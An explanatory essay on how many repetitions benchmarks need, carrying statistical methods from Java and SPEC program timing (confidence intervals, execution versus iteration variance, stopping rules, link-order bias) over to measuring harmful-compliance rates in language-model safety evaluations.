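# How many repetitions suffice? Repeated-run statistics from performance benchmarking applied to safety evaluations of language models

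## What repeating an evaluation can and cannot estimate

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model does something its developers want it to refuse or avoid. In the most common kind, researchers send the model a list of harmful requests and have a judge, usually a second language model but sometimes a person, label each answer as refusal or compliance. The result is the share of answers that comply. Repeating the procedure with the same model and requests usually gives a slightly different share, so researchers have to decide how many repetitions are enough and how much uncertainty to report.

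People who time computer programs have faced that decision for longer, since a program rarely takes exactly as long twice. They have good methods, but few of their colleagues use them. *Rigorous Benchmarking in Reasonable Time* (Kalibera and Jones, 2013) surveyed 122 papers on programming languages and computer systems. Of the 90 that measured execution time, 71 gave no measure of variation. Statistics are similarly rare in language-model research, where only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any, according to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026).

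### One evaluation, run twice

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 500 harmful requests and collects one answer to each. The judge finds compliance in 40 answers, a rate of 8%. The next day the evaluator repeats the evaluation on the same, unchanged model, and the judge finds compliance in 47 answers, or 9.4%.

The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal in one run and instructions in another. The hardware can also add numbers in a different order depending on its workload, and the resulting rounding differences can change which token is chosen even when random sampling is turned off. If a language model judges the responses, it may label the same text differently when run twice.

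How much variation the judge adds depends on what it has to decide. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) found that the judge gave different verdicts on two byte-identical answers in 0.44% of such pairs from one small open model and 3.61% from another. Judges are much less consistent when choosing the better of two good answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two judge models each compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. This was a stress test, because Yagubyan chose closely matched pairs and shuffled the order of the answers between trials. Because of the shuffling, some reversals may come from a bias toward whichever answer came first. On a similar kind of task, *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that its most reliable judge gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

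In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran a real evaluation similar to the imaginary one. They put 440 unsafe requests to small open models five times at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token). The results varied enough that a researcher's interpretation could depend on whether the model had a "lucky" run. The judge ran at temperature zero, so most of the variation presumably came from the answers.

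### The arithmetic of a single run

Each answer scores 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal. The *mean* is the average score, here 0.08. The *standard deviation*, s, measures how far single scores typically lie from the mean. It is the square root of their average squared distance from the mean. When every score is 0 or 1 and a share p of them are ones, s equals √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.271 for p = 0.08.

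An evaluator cares less about the scatter of single scores than about the scatter of the mean. If one could repeat the whole experiment many times, each repetition would give its own mean, and the standard deviation of those means is the *standard error*. For n independent scores it equals s/√n, so for a proportion:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.08 × 0.92/500) ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points. A *95% confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the mean to 1.96 above it, because averages of many independent scores follow a bell-shaped (normal) curve closely, and 95% of such a curve lies within that distance of its centre. Here the interval is 8% ± 2.4 points, from 5.6% to 10.4%. The 95% describes the procedure. As Kalibera and Jones explain it, researchers who construct such an interval in every study, by sound methods, can expect about 95% of their intervals to contain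 the true mean. Any particular interval either contains it or does not.

The distance of 2.4 points from the centre to either end is the half-width, h. Turning the formula round gives the approximate number of answers needed for a chosen half-width:

n ≈ (1.96 s/h)²

To estimate the rate to within ±2 points, the evaluator needs about 707 answers, and to within ±1 point, about 2,828. Halving the half-width quadruples the number of answers needed. The formula requires a value for s before the experiment is run, so evaluators estimate it from a small pilot run or use the worst case, s = 0.5, which would require 9,604 answers for ±1 point.

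Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a harmless response rate of 94.67% (± 0.73%) on single harmful requests in seven languages. If the 0.73 is a 95% half-width and the answers are independent, the rate comes from about 3,600 answers. The same model scored 99.53% with the instructions that Anthropic adds on its consumer website. Repeating the evaluation without those instructions, however many times, would not have revealed this gap of nearly five points. Repetition makes a harm rate more precise only for the particular prompts, settings and judge used.

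This calculation also fails when none of the 500 answers is harmful. Both p and the standard error are then 0, so the interval shrinks to a single point, even though 500 harmless answers don't prove that the model will never give a harmful one.

### Ten copies of one answer

Both formulas hold only for scores that are independent and identically distributed. Scores are *identically distributed* when the same chance process produced them all, using the same model, settings and pool of prompts. This condition fails if the provider updates the model partway through a run. Scores are *independent* when knowing one does not help predict another, given the quantity that the evaluator wants to estimate. Kalibera and Jones warn that without these properties the estimates of variance and the confidence interval will be biased.

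In an extreme case, an evaluator could duplicate the 500 scores so that the file contains each one ten times. The file would then hold 5,000 scores, 400 of them ones, and the mean would still be 8%. With n = 5,000, the formula would give a standard error of 0.38 percentage points and an interval of 8% ± 0.75 points. The interval would be more than three times narrower, even though the copies add no information.

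Partial duplication is common, and it can affect prompts as well as answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a mathematics test that poses each question in several languages. A model that fails a question in French is likely to fail it in German too, and once Miller allowed for this, the standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. Similarly, 500 harmful requests made by phrasing 50 ideas ten ways each are not 500 independent prompts.

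### Two models with the same score

When a model gives ten fresh answers to each of the 500 requests, the answers to any one request may all have the same result, as copies would. For example, two models could both score 8%. The consistent model complies with the same 40 requests every time and refuses the other 460. The erratic model complies with any request with probability 0.08 each time.

Distinguishing the consistent model from the erratic one takes at least two runs, because a single run gives only one answer per request and can't show whether a second answer would agree. Between two runs, the consistent model will have no flips (changes in the label of a request), while the erratic model will have about 74 (500 × 2 × 0.08 × 0.92).

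The erratic model has only *answer variance*, which is variation among answers to the same prompt. The consistent model has only *prompt variance*, which is variation among prompts in their average score. Real models have both, and the two add up to the total variance. In at least one setting, real models were closer to the consistent model. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five attempts per problem at a low temperature. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems.

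### Four questions

Whether ten runs are plenty or useless depends on what the evaluator wants to know. At least four different questions hide behind the phrase "how safe is the model":

1. What is the average harm rate on this set of prompts?
2. What would the average be over similar prompts?
3. What label does one particular prompt usually get?
4. How likely is at least one failure in many uses?

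The average on a fixed set is the right target when the set itself matters, for instance when a developer wants to know whether a repair has worked on the requests that used to cause trouble. Only answer variance counts here. For the consistent model, a single run gives the exact rate, so the uncertainty is zero rather than the ± 2.4 points computed above. For the erratic model, ± 2.4 is correct, and ten runs reduce it to ± 0.75, the same width that the pasted file produced without adding any information.

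More often, evaluators want to draw conclusions about requests that are not on the list. They then treat the 500 prompts as a random draw from a much larger population, as Miller does, and prompt variance enters the calculation. The consistent model is now the harder one to measure, because every run repeats the same 500 outcomes. A thousand runs would leave its interval at ± 2.4 points, and only new prompts would narrow it. For the erratic model, a new answer to an old prompt narrows the interval as much as an answer to a new prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that researchers who run a test several times and report the spread of the results have measured only answer variance, however many runs they make.

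*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 2026) treats the two averages as separate quantities, benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. NIST's announcement of the publication, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not over the wider population.

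Confusing the two averages makes the interval too narrow for one and too wide for the other. Zhou and colleagues pooled the five runs of their 99 problems into 495 results and computed the interval as if all were independent. For new problems, it was about 2.05 times too narrow, because five attempts at the same problem tend to give similar results. For the fixed set, it was about 1.96 times too wide, because the formula counted stable differences in difficulty as chance variation. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes a common case where the same mistake would be easy to make. A well-known index of model quality runs a 30-question mathematics test ten times and a test of over 12,000 questions once. The ten runs yield 300 answers to only 30 different questions. The paper's remedy is to average the repeated answers to each question first and then treat the question as the unit.

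Answering the second question requires assuming that the harmful requests are a random sample. They rarely are, because somebody wrote or selected them, and no calculation can correct for this. Zhou and colleagues call the assumption an idealisation even for their own problems, which they took from a public website strictly by recency. An interval "over similar prompts" is reliable only to the extent that the prompts on the list resemble the ones users will type.

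Answers to the other 499 prompts contribute nothing to the label of a single prompt. The number of answers that label needs depends on how close the prompt's probability of compliance is to one half. At a probability of 10%, a single answer gives the usual label (refusal) 90% of the time, and the majority of three answers gives it 97% of the time. At 40%, a single answer gives the usual label 60% of the time, the majority of three 65%, and the majority of eleven only about 75%. A researcher who wants a list of the prompts that a model refuses may therefore need one answer for most prompts and dozens for a few. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) objects on these grounds to benchmarks that use a single response to represent a model's behaviour.

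Finally, a developer may care more about whether harm happens at all than about the average failure rate. If each use fails independently with probability q, the chance of at least one failure in k uses is 1 − (1 − q)^k. Although both models score 8%, someone who sends the erratic model the same request 50 times has a 98.5% chance of getting compliance at least once, while with the consistent model the chance is zero for 460 of the requests and 100% for the other 40. An evaluation can also miss rare failures. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 61% chance of getting through 500 prompts without a failure, but it will fail about ten times in 10,000 uses.

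The cases below address these questions, starting with program timing. There, the quantity being estimated is nearly always an average, and the difficulty is choosing which part of the experiment to repeat.

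## Java and SPEC benchmarks: choosing how many builds, executions and iterations

A Java program runs inside another program, the Java virtual machine, which translates the code into machine instructions while the program runs and optimises the parts that run most often. It finds those parts by sampling, so two executions of the same program can produce different machine code. Garbage collection (the automatic clean-up of unused memory) also starts at different moments, and the operating system schedules the program's threads in a different order. These differences change how long the program takes.

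Researchers can repeat a timing experiment at three levels. A *build* turns source code into an executable file, and an *execution* runs that file. Within an execution, a benchmark can repeat the same work many times, and each repeat is an *iteration*. Another iteration takes only as long as the work itself, while a new execution also takes time to start up. A new build of OpenJDK, a widely used virtual machine, took Kalibera and Jones about 20 minutes.

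### The best of several times

For years, researchers had no agreed way to turn such measurements into a result. In *Statistically Rigorous Java Performance Evaluation*, Georges, Buytaert and Eeckhout (2007) surveyed 50 papers and found that 16 did not state their method. Ten reported the best of several run times, eight the average, and a few the median, the second best or the worst. Only four gave confidence intervals.

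Georges and colleagues proposed one procedure for short programs and another for long-running ones. The time of a short program includes loading and translating the code, so the researcher launches the virtual machine repeatedly and times one iteration per launch. The researcher discards the first measurement because the first launch leaves libraries in memory and data in the disk cache that speed up the later ones. The interval is calculated as in the previous section, except that with fewer than 30 measurements a larger factor from Student's t-distribution replaces 1.96, because the standard deviation is itself an estimate. The factor is 2.78 for five measurements and 2.05 for 30.

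Long-running programs spend most of their time in a *steady state*, after the virtual machine has done most of its optimising. To measure this state, the researcher runs iterations within each execution until the standard deviation of the last few, say ten, falls below 1% or 2% of their mean. The researcher then averages those ten to get one number per execution, and computes the confidence interval from these averages alone. Iterations within an execution are not independent because they share the same optimised code, but averages from separate executions should be.

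Georges and colleagues compared five garbage collectors on 14 benchmarks, with 21 memory sizes and three types of machine. They checked whether the older methods led to the same conclusions as confidence intervals from 30 executions. For start-up times, the older methods gave a winner despite overlapping intervals in up to 16% of comparisons, and some methods gave the wrong winner in more than 3%. For the steady state, they gave a winner despite overlapping intervals in more than 20% of comparisons when differences of 1% or more counted, and in more than 5% when only differences of 3% or more did.

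These percentages measure disagreement with the paper's own method, since the true ranking was unknown. Still, as the number of executions grew from 3 to 30, the average and the median came closer to that method's results, while the best and worst times did not. A small database benchmark shows why. One collector clearly beat another when judged by the best of 30 times, although their averages were nearly equal. The apparent winner had at least one very fast execution and many unremarkable ones.

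### When iterations become independent

Kalibera and Jones kept the idea of averaging within executions, but they did not trust an automatic rule to recognise the steady state. The early iterations, or *warm-up*, are slow because the virtual machine is still loading and translating code. Kalibera and Jones call a benchmark *initialised* once this obvious overhead has gone, and *independent* once the times of further iterations are independent and identically distributed, which is a stricter condition. Collecting several iterations from one execution makes sense only once the benchmark is independent.

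They tested for independence on DaCapo, a collection of real Java programs that researchers use as benchmarks. They launched each program three times, with 300 iterations per launch, plotted the times in order and cut off the part at the start that still showed a pattern. Two kinds of plot then tested the remainder. A *lag plot* sets each time against the time h iterations earlier, and they drew it for h from 1 to 4. Independent times give a shapeless cloud, and any visible shape is a sign of dependence. An *autocorrelation plot* shows, for each lag h, the correlation

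ρ(h) = E[(Yₜ − μ)(Yₜ₋ₕ − μ)] / σ²

where Yₜ is the time of iteration t, μ the mean and σ² the variance. At lag 0 the correlation is always 1. At other lags independent times should give values near 0, and with 300 of them about 95% of the values should lie within ±0.11. The eye finds patterns in noise, so a script drew every plot a second time with the same data in random order. Shuffling destroys any dependence, which means that a systematic difference between the two versions reveals it. With practice, the inspection took less than a minute per benchmark.

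Of 22 benchmarks with large inputs, 7 did not reach independent iteration times within 300 iterations on an AMD machine, and 10 did not on an Intel machine. Four failed on both. In some benchmarks the times drifted slowly, in some they jumped to a new level after a certain number of iterations, and in some they alternated between a shorter and a longer time. The researchers also could not reuse one machine's warm-up length on another, since one benchmark needed 128 iterations to become independent on the AMD machine and 8 on the Intel one.

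Automatic rules did badly on the same data. On the AMD machine, the search program lusearch9 was independent after 5 iterations, but the rule of Georges and colleagues required 247. On the Intel machine, the rule was met after 8 iterations of luindex6, although the benchmark took 13 even to become initialised.

If a benchmark's iterations do not become independent in a reasonable time, Kalibera and Jones advise taking the same single iteration from every execution. They choose the first iteration by which the benchmark is initialised on all the systems being compared. Additional measurements then come only from additional executions. The choice of iteration can shift the result by tens of percent, so taking the 8th in one execution and the 20th in the next may add more noise than the difference under study.

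SPEC CPU, a standard suite for processors and compilers, allows only one iteration per execution, so Kalibera and Jones tested whether successive executions were independent. They ran each of its 12 integer benchmarks 30 times on two machines. All 12 passed on one machine and 10 passed on the other. The remaining two drifted for at least 20 executions, one getting slower and the other faster. For the benchmarks that passed, one execution per build was enough instead of the usual three, which saved about seven hours.

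Restarting a program, or even the whole computer, doesn't guarantee that runs are independent. In *Taming Performance Variability*, Maricq, Duplyakin and colleagues (2018) spent ten months measuring 835 servers in a research cloud where each server has only one user at a time. The write speed of one solid-state drive rose and fell in a regular cycle, and the effect of earlier tests could last for weeks and through several reboots. The likely cause is that the drive postponed some of the work of erasing old data. Maricq and colleagues recommend running experiments in random order and, much as Kalibera and Jones do, comparing the results in their original order with a shuffled copy.

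### Where to spend the time

Once a benchmark's iterations are independent, the researcher can gain precision by running more iterations or more executions. Iterations take less time, but they reduce only the variation within an execution. Kalibera and Jones use a pilot experiment of 20 to 30 repetitions at each level to find the best balance.

Take a pilot with r₂ executions and r₁ iterations in each. The researcher first computes the variance of the iterations within each execution and averages it over the executions, which gives S₁². Next comes S₂², the variance of the execution means. This second number is too large as a measure of how much executions really differ, since the mean of r₁ noisy iterations would vary somewhat even if all executions were alike. The correction subtracts that part:

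T₁² = S₁²

T₂² = S₂² − S₁²/r₁

If T₂² is negative or close to zero, executions add almost no variation of their own and don't need to be repeated, as long as there is a higher level to repeat. With builds as a third level, the same calculation gives T₃² = S₃² − S₂²/r₂, where S₃² is the variance of the build means.

In *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals*, the longer technical report behind their method, Kalibera and Jones (2020) work through a toy case with three builds, two executions of each build and two iterations per execution. S₁² is 16.5 and S₂² is 2.6, so T₂² = 2.6 − 16.5/2 ≈ −5.7. Because T₂² is negative, they drop the level of executions and launch each build only once.

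The remaining ingredient is cost. Let c₁ be the time for one more iteration and c₂ the time to launch a new execution and bring it to the independent state. For an experiment with two levels,

variance of the overall mean = T₂²/r₂ + T₁²/(r₁r₂)

total time = r₂(c₂ + r₁c₁)

Doubling the number of executions halves the variance and doubles the time, so the product of the two does not depend on r₂. The best r₁ is the one that makes this product smallest:

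r₁ = √[(c₂/c₁) × (T₁²/T₂²)], rounded up

The general formula has the same form for each pair of neighbouring levels. It gives a high number of iterations when executions are slow to start or when most of the variation arises within them. It gives no count for the highest level, because repetitions there always add precision and the researcher can continue until there are enough.

The benchmark bloat6 takes 35.5 seconds per iteration and 110 seconds to start and warm up. Its times vary by 14.0% of the mean between iterations and by 2.7% between executions. The formula gives √(110/35.5) × (14.0/2.7) ≈ 9.1, which rounds up to 10 iterations per execution. The benchmark lusearch9 takes 1.7 seconds per iteration and 12.3 seconds to start and warm up. Its times vary by 3.4% between iterations and by 30.3% between executions. The formula gives √(12.3/1.7) × (3.4/30.3) ≈ 0.3, which rounds up to 1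 iteration per execution.

A poor choice of iteration count can make an experiment take much longer. By the same equations, a researcher who took only one iteration from each execution of bloat6 would need about 2.4 times as long to reach the same precision. Taking ten from each execution of lusearch9 would double the time. The exact count matters much less near the optimum, where taking 30 iterations of bloat6 instead of 10 would add about 30% to the time.

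Builds mattered little for DaCapo on Kalibera and Jones's machine. Of 24 benchmarks, only one varied much more across 30 builds of the virtual machine (9%) than across 30 executions of a single build (3%), so they did not repeat builds for DaCapo. For SPEC CPU, they made a new build for every execution to average over different arrangements of code in memory, which the next section discusses.

### An interval from execution means

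After the pilot, the researcher runs the real experiment with the chosen counts and computes the interval from its data alone. For two levels it is

Ȳ ± t × √(S₂²/r₂)

where Ȳ is the mean of all the measurements and t the factor from Student's distribution for r₂ executions. Only the execution means enter S₂², and only the number of executions appears under the root. The iterations still help, because they make each execution mean less noisy.

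Suppose a researcher collected ten iterations from each of 18 executions of lusearch9. Treating the 180 times as independent would give a half-width of about 4.5% of the mean, while using the 18 execution means would give about 15%. Like the pasted copies in the previous section, most of the 180 measurements repeat the information in the first measurement from the same execution.

Bulej, Horký and Tůma (2017), in *Do We Teach Useful Statistics For Performance Evaluation?*, measured the *coverage* of such intervals, which is how often they contain the true mean. They recorded many more executions than a normal study would and treated the mean of all of them as the true mean. They then repeatedly drew small random sets of executions and computed an interval from each. On a benchmark with 40 iterations per execution, intervals from the merged iterations usually missed the true mean, even with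 many executions, whereas intervals from execution means had roughly the intended coverage.

Bulej and colleagues also timed two small routines, one with occasional very long times and one whose times fell into two clusters. Even the intervals from execution means missed surprisingly often for these routines. Such intervals rely on the means following a bell-shaped curve, which may not happen with only a handful of executions when the times are badly skewed.

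In the same experiments, when Bulej and colleagues drew two samples of five executions from the same benchmark, tests on the merged iterations found a difference 70% to 80% of the time, although none existed. Five executions were enough to find a real difference of 5% in a well-behaved benchmark, but the routine with the long tail needed 30 executions, or 30,000 individual measurements.

### From five executions to more than a thousand

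With the number of iterations settled, Kalibera and Jones could work out how many executions each benchmark needs for a given half-width, expressed as a share of the mean. These are their results for the four DaCapo programs that vary noticeably between executions and become independent quickly:

| Benchmark | One more iteration | New execution | Variation between iterations | Variation between executions | Iterations per execution | Executions for ±5% | Executions for ±2.5% | Executions for ±1% |
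|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bloat6 | 35.5 s | 110.0 s | 14.0% | 2.7% | 10 | 7 | 18 | 99 |
| lusearch9 | 1.7 s | 12.3 s | 3.4% | 30.3% | 1 | 139 | 548 | over 1,000 |
| xalan6 | 10.8 s | 24.6 s | 7.2% | 8.9% | 2 | 15 | 52 | 311 |
| xalan9 | 6.7 s | 71.8 s | 3.5% | 0.8% | 15 | under 5 | under 5 | 10 |

The simple formula from the previous section gives (1.96 × 30.3/2.5)² ≈ 564 executions, close to the figure of 548. For a half-width of 1%, it gives about 3,500. A large count doesn't always mean a long experiment. At the published times, 548 short executions of lusearch9 take about two hours, slightly less time than 18 long executions of bloat6.

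SPEC CPU is much steadier. Five of its 12 benchmarks needed fewer than five executions for a half-width of 0.5%, and the most variable needed 48. At 1%, no benchmark needed more than 14. Kalibera and Jones still recommend at least five executions, because with fewer the variance estimate is unreliable. They also warn against copying their counts, because the counts are likely to differ on other machines.

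Data from Maricq and colleagues show how large those differences can be. They asked how many measurements it takes to estimate the median speed of a server component to within 1%. They preferred the median because a standard test rejected a normal distribution for 710 of 713 combinations of hardware and benchmark. A confidence interval for the median needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Its endpoints are two of the sorted measurements, for example the 40th and the 61st of 100 for 95% confidence.

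No simple formula predicts how fast such an interval shrinks, so Maricq and colleagues built a tool, CONFIRM, that estimates this from past measurements. It draws 200 random subsets of ten measurements, computes the interval for each, and averages the lower ends and the upper ends. It repeats this with larger subsets until the average interval lies within 1% of the median. One test of hard disks at a site in Wisconsin needed 12 measurements. The same test needed 121 on a different model of disk at another site, and 670 when it sent those disks one request at a time instead of thousands.

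A single unusual machine can affect the number of repetitions needed as much as the type of hardware does. In a memory test on nine servers, 10 to 33 measurements were enough, depending on the settings. Adding one badly performing server raised this to between 54 and 68. The standard deviation alone did not reliably predict the number needed. One set of measurements with a standard deviation of 9.0% of the mean needed about 240 repetitions, while another with 8.1% needed 670.

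These counts probably understate the uncertainty, because the 670 measurements came from only 82 disks and CONFIRM draws measurements without regard to the disk that produced them. If some disks are consistently faster than others, several measurements of one disk are not independent evidence about disks of that model. By Kalibera and Jones's reasoning, the disk would be the highest level, and the interval should be computed from one summary value per disk.

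### Comparing two systems

Researchers usually time programs to compare two systems. Of the 90 papers that timed programs in the survey by Kalibera and Jones, 65 reported a ratio of execution times, but only three attempted an interval for it. One of the three was their own, and the other two seem to have ignored the uncertainty in the older system's time. Precision matters because the gains are often small. An earlier survey by other researchers put the median reported speed-up at 10%.

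The usual alternative is a significance test, which calculates how likely the observed difference, or a larger one, would be if the two systems were equally fast. Kalibera and Jones object that with enough measurements almost any difference becomes significant, even a trivial one. Checking whether two 95% intervals overlap, by contrast, misses real differences, because for normally distributed data it gives a false positive less than 1% of the time instead of 5%.

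They recommend reporting the size of the difference together with its uncertainty, in what statisticians call an *effect-size confidence interval*. If the old system has mean time Y and half-width h, and the new one Y′ and h′, a method that Edgar Fieller published in 1954 gives the two ends of the interval for the ratio Y′/Y:

[YY′ ∓ √((YY′)² − (Y² − h²)(Y′² − h′²))] / (Y² − h²)

For narrow intervals, the half-width of the ratio is approximately (Y′/Y) × √((h/Y)² + (h′/Y′)²). Suppose a program took 100 ± 2 seconds before an optimisation and takes 90 ± 2 seconds after it. The ratio is 0.90, and the formula gives an interval from 0.873 to 0.927. The researcher can report that the new version takes 10% less time, give or take 2.7 percentage points.

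When two systems are about equally fast and equally variable, the interval for their ratio is √2 times as wide, in relative terms, as the interval for either system. A researcher who wants the ratio to within 1% therefore needs about twice as many executions of each system as the tables list for a single system. The best number of iterations per execution stays the same.

An interval also makes it easy to apply a practical threshold. In an example from Kalibera and Jones, someone who cares only about changes of more than 3% would act if the whole interval lies below 0.97 or above 1.03. Kalibera and Jones also describe a way to compute the interval without assuming a normal distribution. Each round draws builds at random from the experiment, with repeats allowed, then draws executions within those builds and measurements within those executions, and computes the ratio. After 1,000 rounds,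 the 25th and 975th smallest ratios are the ends of the interval.

### Stopping when the interval is narrow

All these counts depend on a variance that nobody knows beforehand, so researchers can add executions until the confidence interval is narrow enough. JavaStats, the software that Georges and colleagues released, stops when the interval is within 1% or 2% of the mean, or when it reaches a limit such as 30 executions. Kalibera and Jones also allow this approach. It saves time, because some combinations of program and garbage collector needed only a handful of executions, while others still had wide intervals after 30.

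The drawback is that the width of the interval is also an estimate. If the first few measured times happen to lie close together, the interval is narrow and the experiment ends while the data understate the variation. Further runs correct the estimate when the early times are unusually scattered, but not when the experiment has already stopped.

Suppose that execution times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5% of the mean, and that the target is a 95% confidence interval of ±2.5%. A fixed plan would need about 18 executions. A researcher who instead checks the interval after five executions, and again after every two more, will stop at five in about 4% of experiments, and at most 74% of those intervals will contain the true mean. About 13% of experiments will stop by the ninth execution, and at most 81% of their intervals will contain it. Experiments that stop late have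 coverage above 95%, so overall coverage is still about 94% at best. When times are normally distributed, repeated checking therefore does modest harm on average, mostly to the experiments that stop earliest and so look most efficient.

Stopping as soon as the confidence interval is narrow can seriously mislead when execution times are skewed. For example, a program might take almost exactly 1 second in 90% of executions and 2 seconds in the rest, for an average of 1.1 seconds. The first five executions are all fast 59% of the time. The interval is then very narrow and centered near 1 second, so the experiment stops with a wrong answer. With a fixed plan of 30 executions, the chance of seeing no slow one is only 4%.

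The simplest protection is to fix the number of executions in advance from a pilot and to leave the pilot out of the final interval. A misleading pilot can then waste time or reduce precision, but it doesn't affect coverage. Another option is a two-stage procedure that Charles Stein published in 1945, in which the researcher uses the variance of the first executions to set the total and doesn't check it again. After, say, ten executions with standard deviation s, the total becomes (2.26 × s/h)², where h is the target half-width and 2.26 is the t factor for ten measurements. The final interval is the mean of all the executions ± h. If execution times are normally distributed, its coverage is at least 95%. The procedure requires few extra executions; in the example above, a typical first stage would lead to 21 instead of 18.

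A researcher who wants to check the results more often can compensate by widening the intervals. With five planned checks, using a 99% interval at each keeps the total chance that any interval misses the true mean below 5%, but reaching a given width then takes about 73% more measurements than with 95% intervals. *Confidence sequences* allow any number of checks. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval for each sample size, with at least a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true mean. The most dependable sequences require a known upper and lower limit for each measurement. Safety evaluation labels meet this requirement because they are always 0 or 1, but execution times have no natural upper limit.

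### The case for the minimum

Some researchers think averages and intervals should not be used for timing at all. In *Robust benchmarking in noisy environments*, Chen, Revels and Edelman argue that timing measurements are rarely independent or identically distributed. They repeated four benchmarks in the programming language Julia many times, averaging 10,000 measurements in each trial. Even these averages did not follow a bell-shaped curve. Some were skewed, some drifted upwards, and some jumped between two levels.

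Their explanation starts from the idea that a program with fixed instructions has an ideal time, t₀, and that interruptions can only add to it:

t = t₀ + X₁τ₁ + X₂τ₂ + …

Here τ₁ is the length of one kind of delay, such as a switch to another program, and X₁ is the number of times it occurs. If no term can be negative, the smallest observed time is closest to t₀. Averaging over more repetitions reduces clock error, but it doesn't remove delays that recur as often as the work. In 100 trials of one benchmark, the means and medians fell into two clusters, while the minimums stayed in one.

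Chen and colleagues also criticise Kalibera and Jones. They point out that many benchmarks have no clear warm-up phase, and that nothing guarantees the times become independent after warm-up. They add that the 2013 paper does not report whether its intervals have the right coverage, and that nobody could inspect plots by hand for the more than 1,300 benchmarks of Julia's standard library. Their automated system, which compares minimum times, has detected dozens of slowdowns of 30% or more.

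The advice to take a single iteration from each execution when a program's iterations stay dependent already allows for that dependence, and the interval of Kalibera and Jones requires independence only at the highest level. The technical report describes simulations meant to estimate coverage, and tests by Bulej and colleagues suggest that intervals from execution means are sound for some programs and too narrow for others.

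The manual work is also less of an obstacle than it was. Japke, Grambow and colleagues (2025), in *μOpTime*, automated the choice of counts for 4,304 small benchmarks in 14 software projects. Their program uses one complete set of measurements to simulate every smaller combination of repetitions, then picks the shortest one whose results are stable enough. This cut the measuring time for Go projects by a median of 76.8%, and at least 80% of the benchmarks stayed within 3% of their original result. The reductions for Java were smaller, with medians of 13% and 27% in two collections of projects. Discarding the warm-up iterations in the first collection raised its median to 43%, because the remaining times were steadier and so fewer were needed.

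The minimum time may be an accident. The *Appendix of the Speedup-Test Protocol* points out that the fastest execution is not necessarily the one with the least noise, and that its speed may have nothing to do with the optimisation under study. A temporary change in the processor's voltage could produce it. This can mislead, as in the study by Georges and colleagues, where one garbage collector won on its single best time.

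The model of Chen and colleagues also assumes that a program executes the same instructions every time, and Java programs don't. Executions of lusearch9 differ by 30% on average, and Java's own sampling and optimising may account for part of the difference. The minimum shows how fast the program can be under ideal conditions, which is useful to a developer checking whether a small change has made the code itself slower. The mean is more useful to someone who has to wait for the program, because it includes the slow executions. A harm rate is an average of the same kind, because users of a language model receive its bad answers along with its good ones.

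## Link order and prompt wording: fixed settings that bias every run

Repetition averages out only what changes from one run to the next. If a fixed detail of the set-up makes every result too high, the average will also be too high, and the confidence interval will not reflect the error. Scientists call this kind of error *measurement bias*.

### An optimisation that helps or hurts

In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) asked whether programs run faster when the gcc compiler optimises them at level O3 instead of the less aggressive O2. For each of the 12 SPEC CPU programs written in C, they divided the running time at O2 by the running time at O3, so a ratio above 1 means O3 helps. They then varied two details that seem irrelevant.

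One was the *link order*. A compiler turns each source file into a piece of machine code, and a program called the linker joins the pieces. Their order affects where the code sits in memory but not what the program computes. Mytkowicz and colleagues linked each program in 33 orders and timed every version five times at each optimization level. For perlbench, which runs scripts in the language Perl, the ratio ranged from 0.92 to 1.10. (Elsewhere the paper gives a slightly smaller range, from a 7% slowdown to an 8% speed-up.) For five of the 12 programs, O3 sped the program up with some link orders and slowed it down with others.

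The other detail was the size of the *Unix environment*, a block of text settings that the operating system loads into memory before a program starts. The researchers lengthened a setting that no program used, 63 bytes at a time. The ratio for perlbench varied between 0.91 and 1.07, with no trend. For lbm, a fluid simulation, it ranged from 0.88 to 1.09. Two people with the same computer and the same program could therefore report a 12% slowdown and a 9% speed-up because one of them had a longer environment.

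A longer environment shifts the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps its local variables, which changes how those variables line up with the processor's caches and buffers. To check this explanation, Mytkowicz and colleagues forced the stack to start at the same address every time. The size of the environment then affected the performance of only perlbench, which also copies the environment to another part of memory.

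Most programs were less sensitive than these two. The median gap between the best and worst link order was 0.02 on one processor and 0.08 on an older one. Even when averaged over all 12 programs, the ratio varied by 7% across 66 set-ups.

### More runs, same error

The confidence intervals around the individual results were narrow, because each set-up gave nearly the same time whenever the researchers repeated it. Suppose a set-up adds a fixed error b to every measurement, and the random variation has standard deviation s. After n independent runs, the average squared distance between the mean and the value that the researcher wants is

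b² + s²/n

More runs reduce only the second term, so the interval narrows around the wrong value and becomes less likely to contain the right one.

Kalibera and Jones distinguish three kinds of variables in an experiment. *Controlled variables*, such as the compiler options, are those whose effect the researcher wants to know. *Random variables*, such as the timing of hardware interrupts, change often, and repetition averages them out. *Uncontrolled variables* stay fixed for most or all of the experiment, though no one chose their values, and they cause bias if they affect the result. The remedy is to find them and make them controlled or random. For example, linking the program in a new random order for each build makes link order a random variable.

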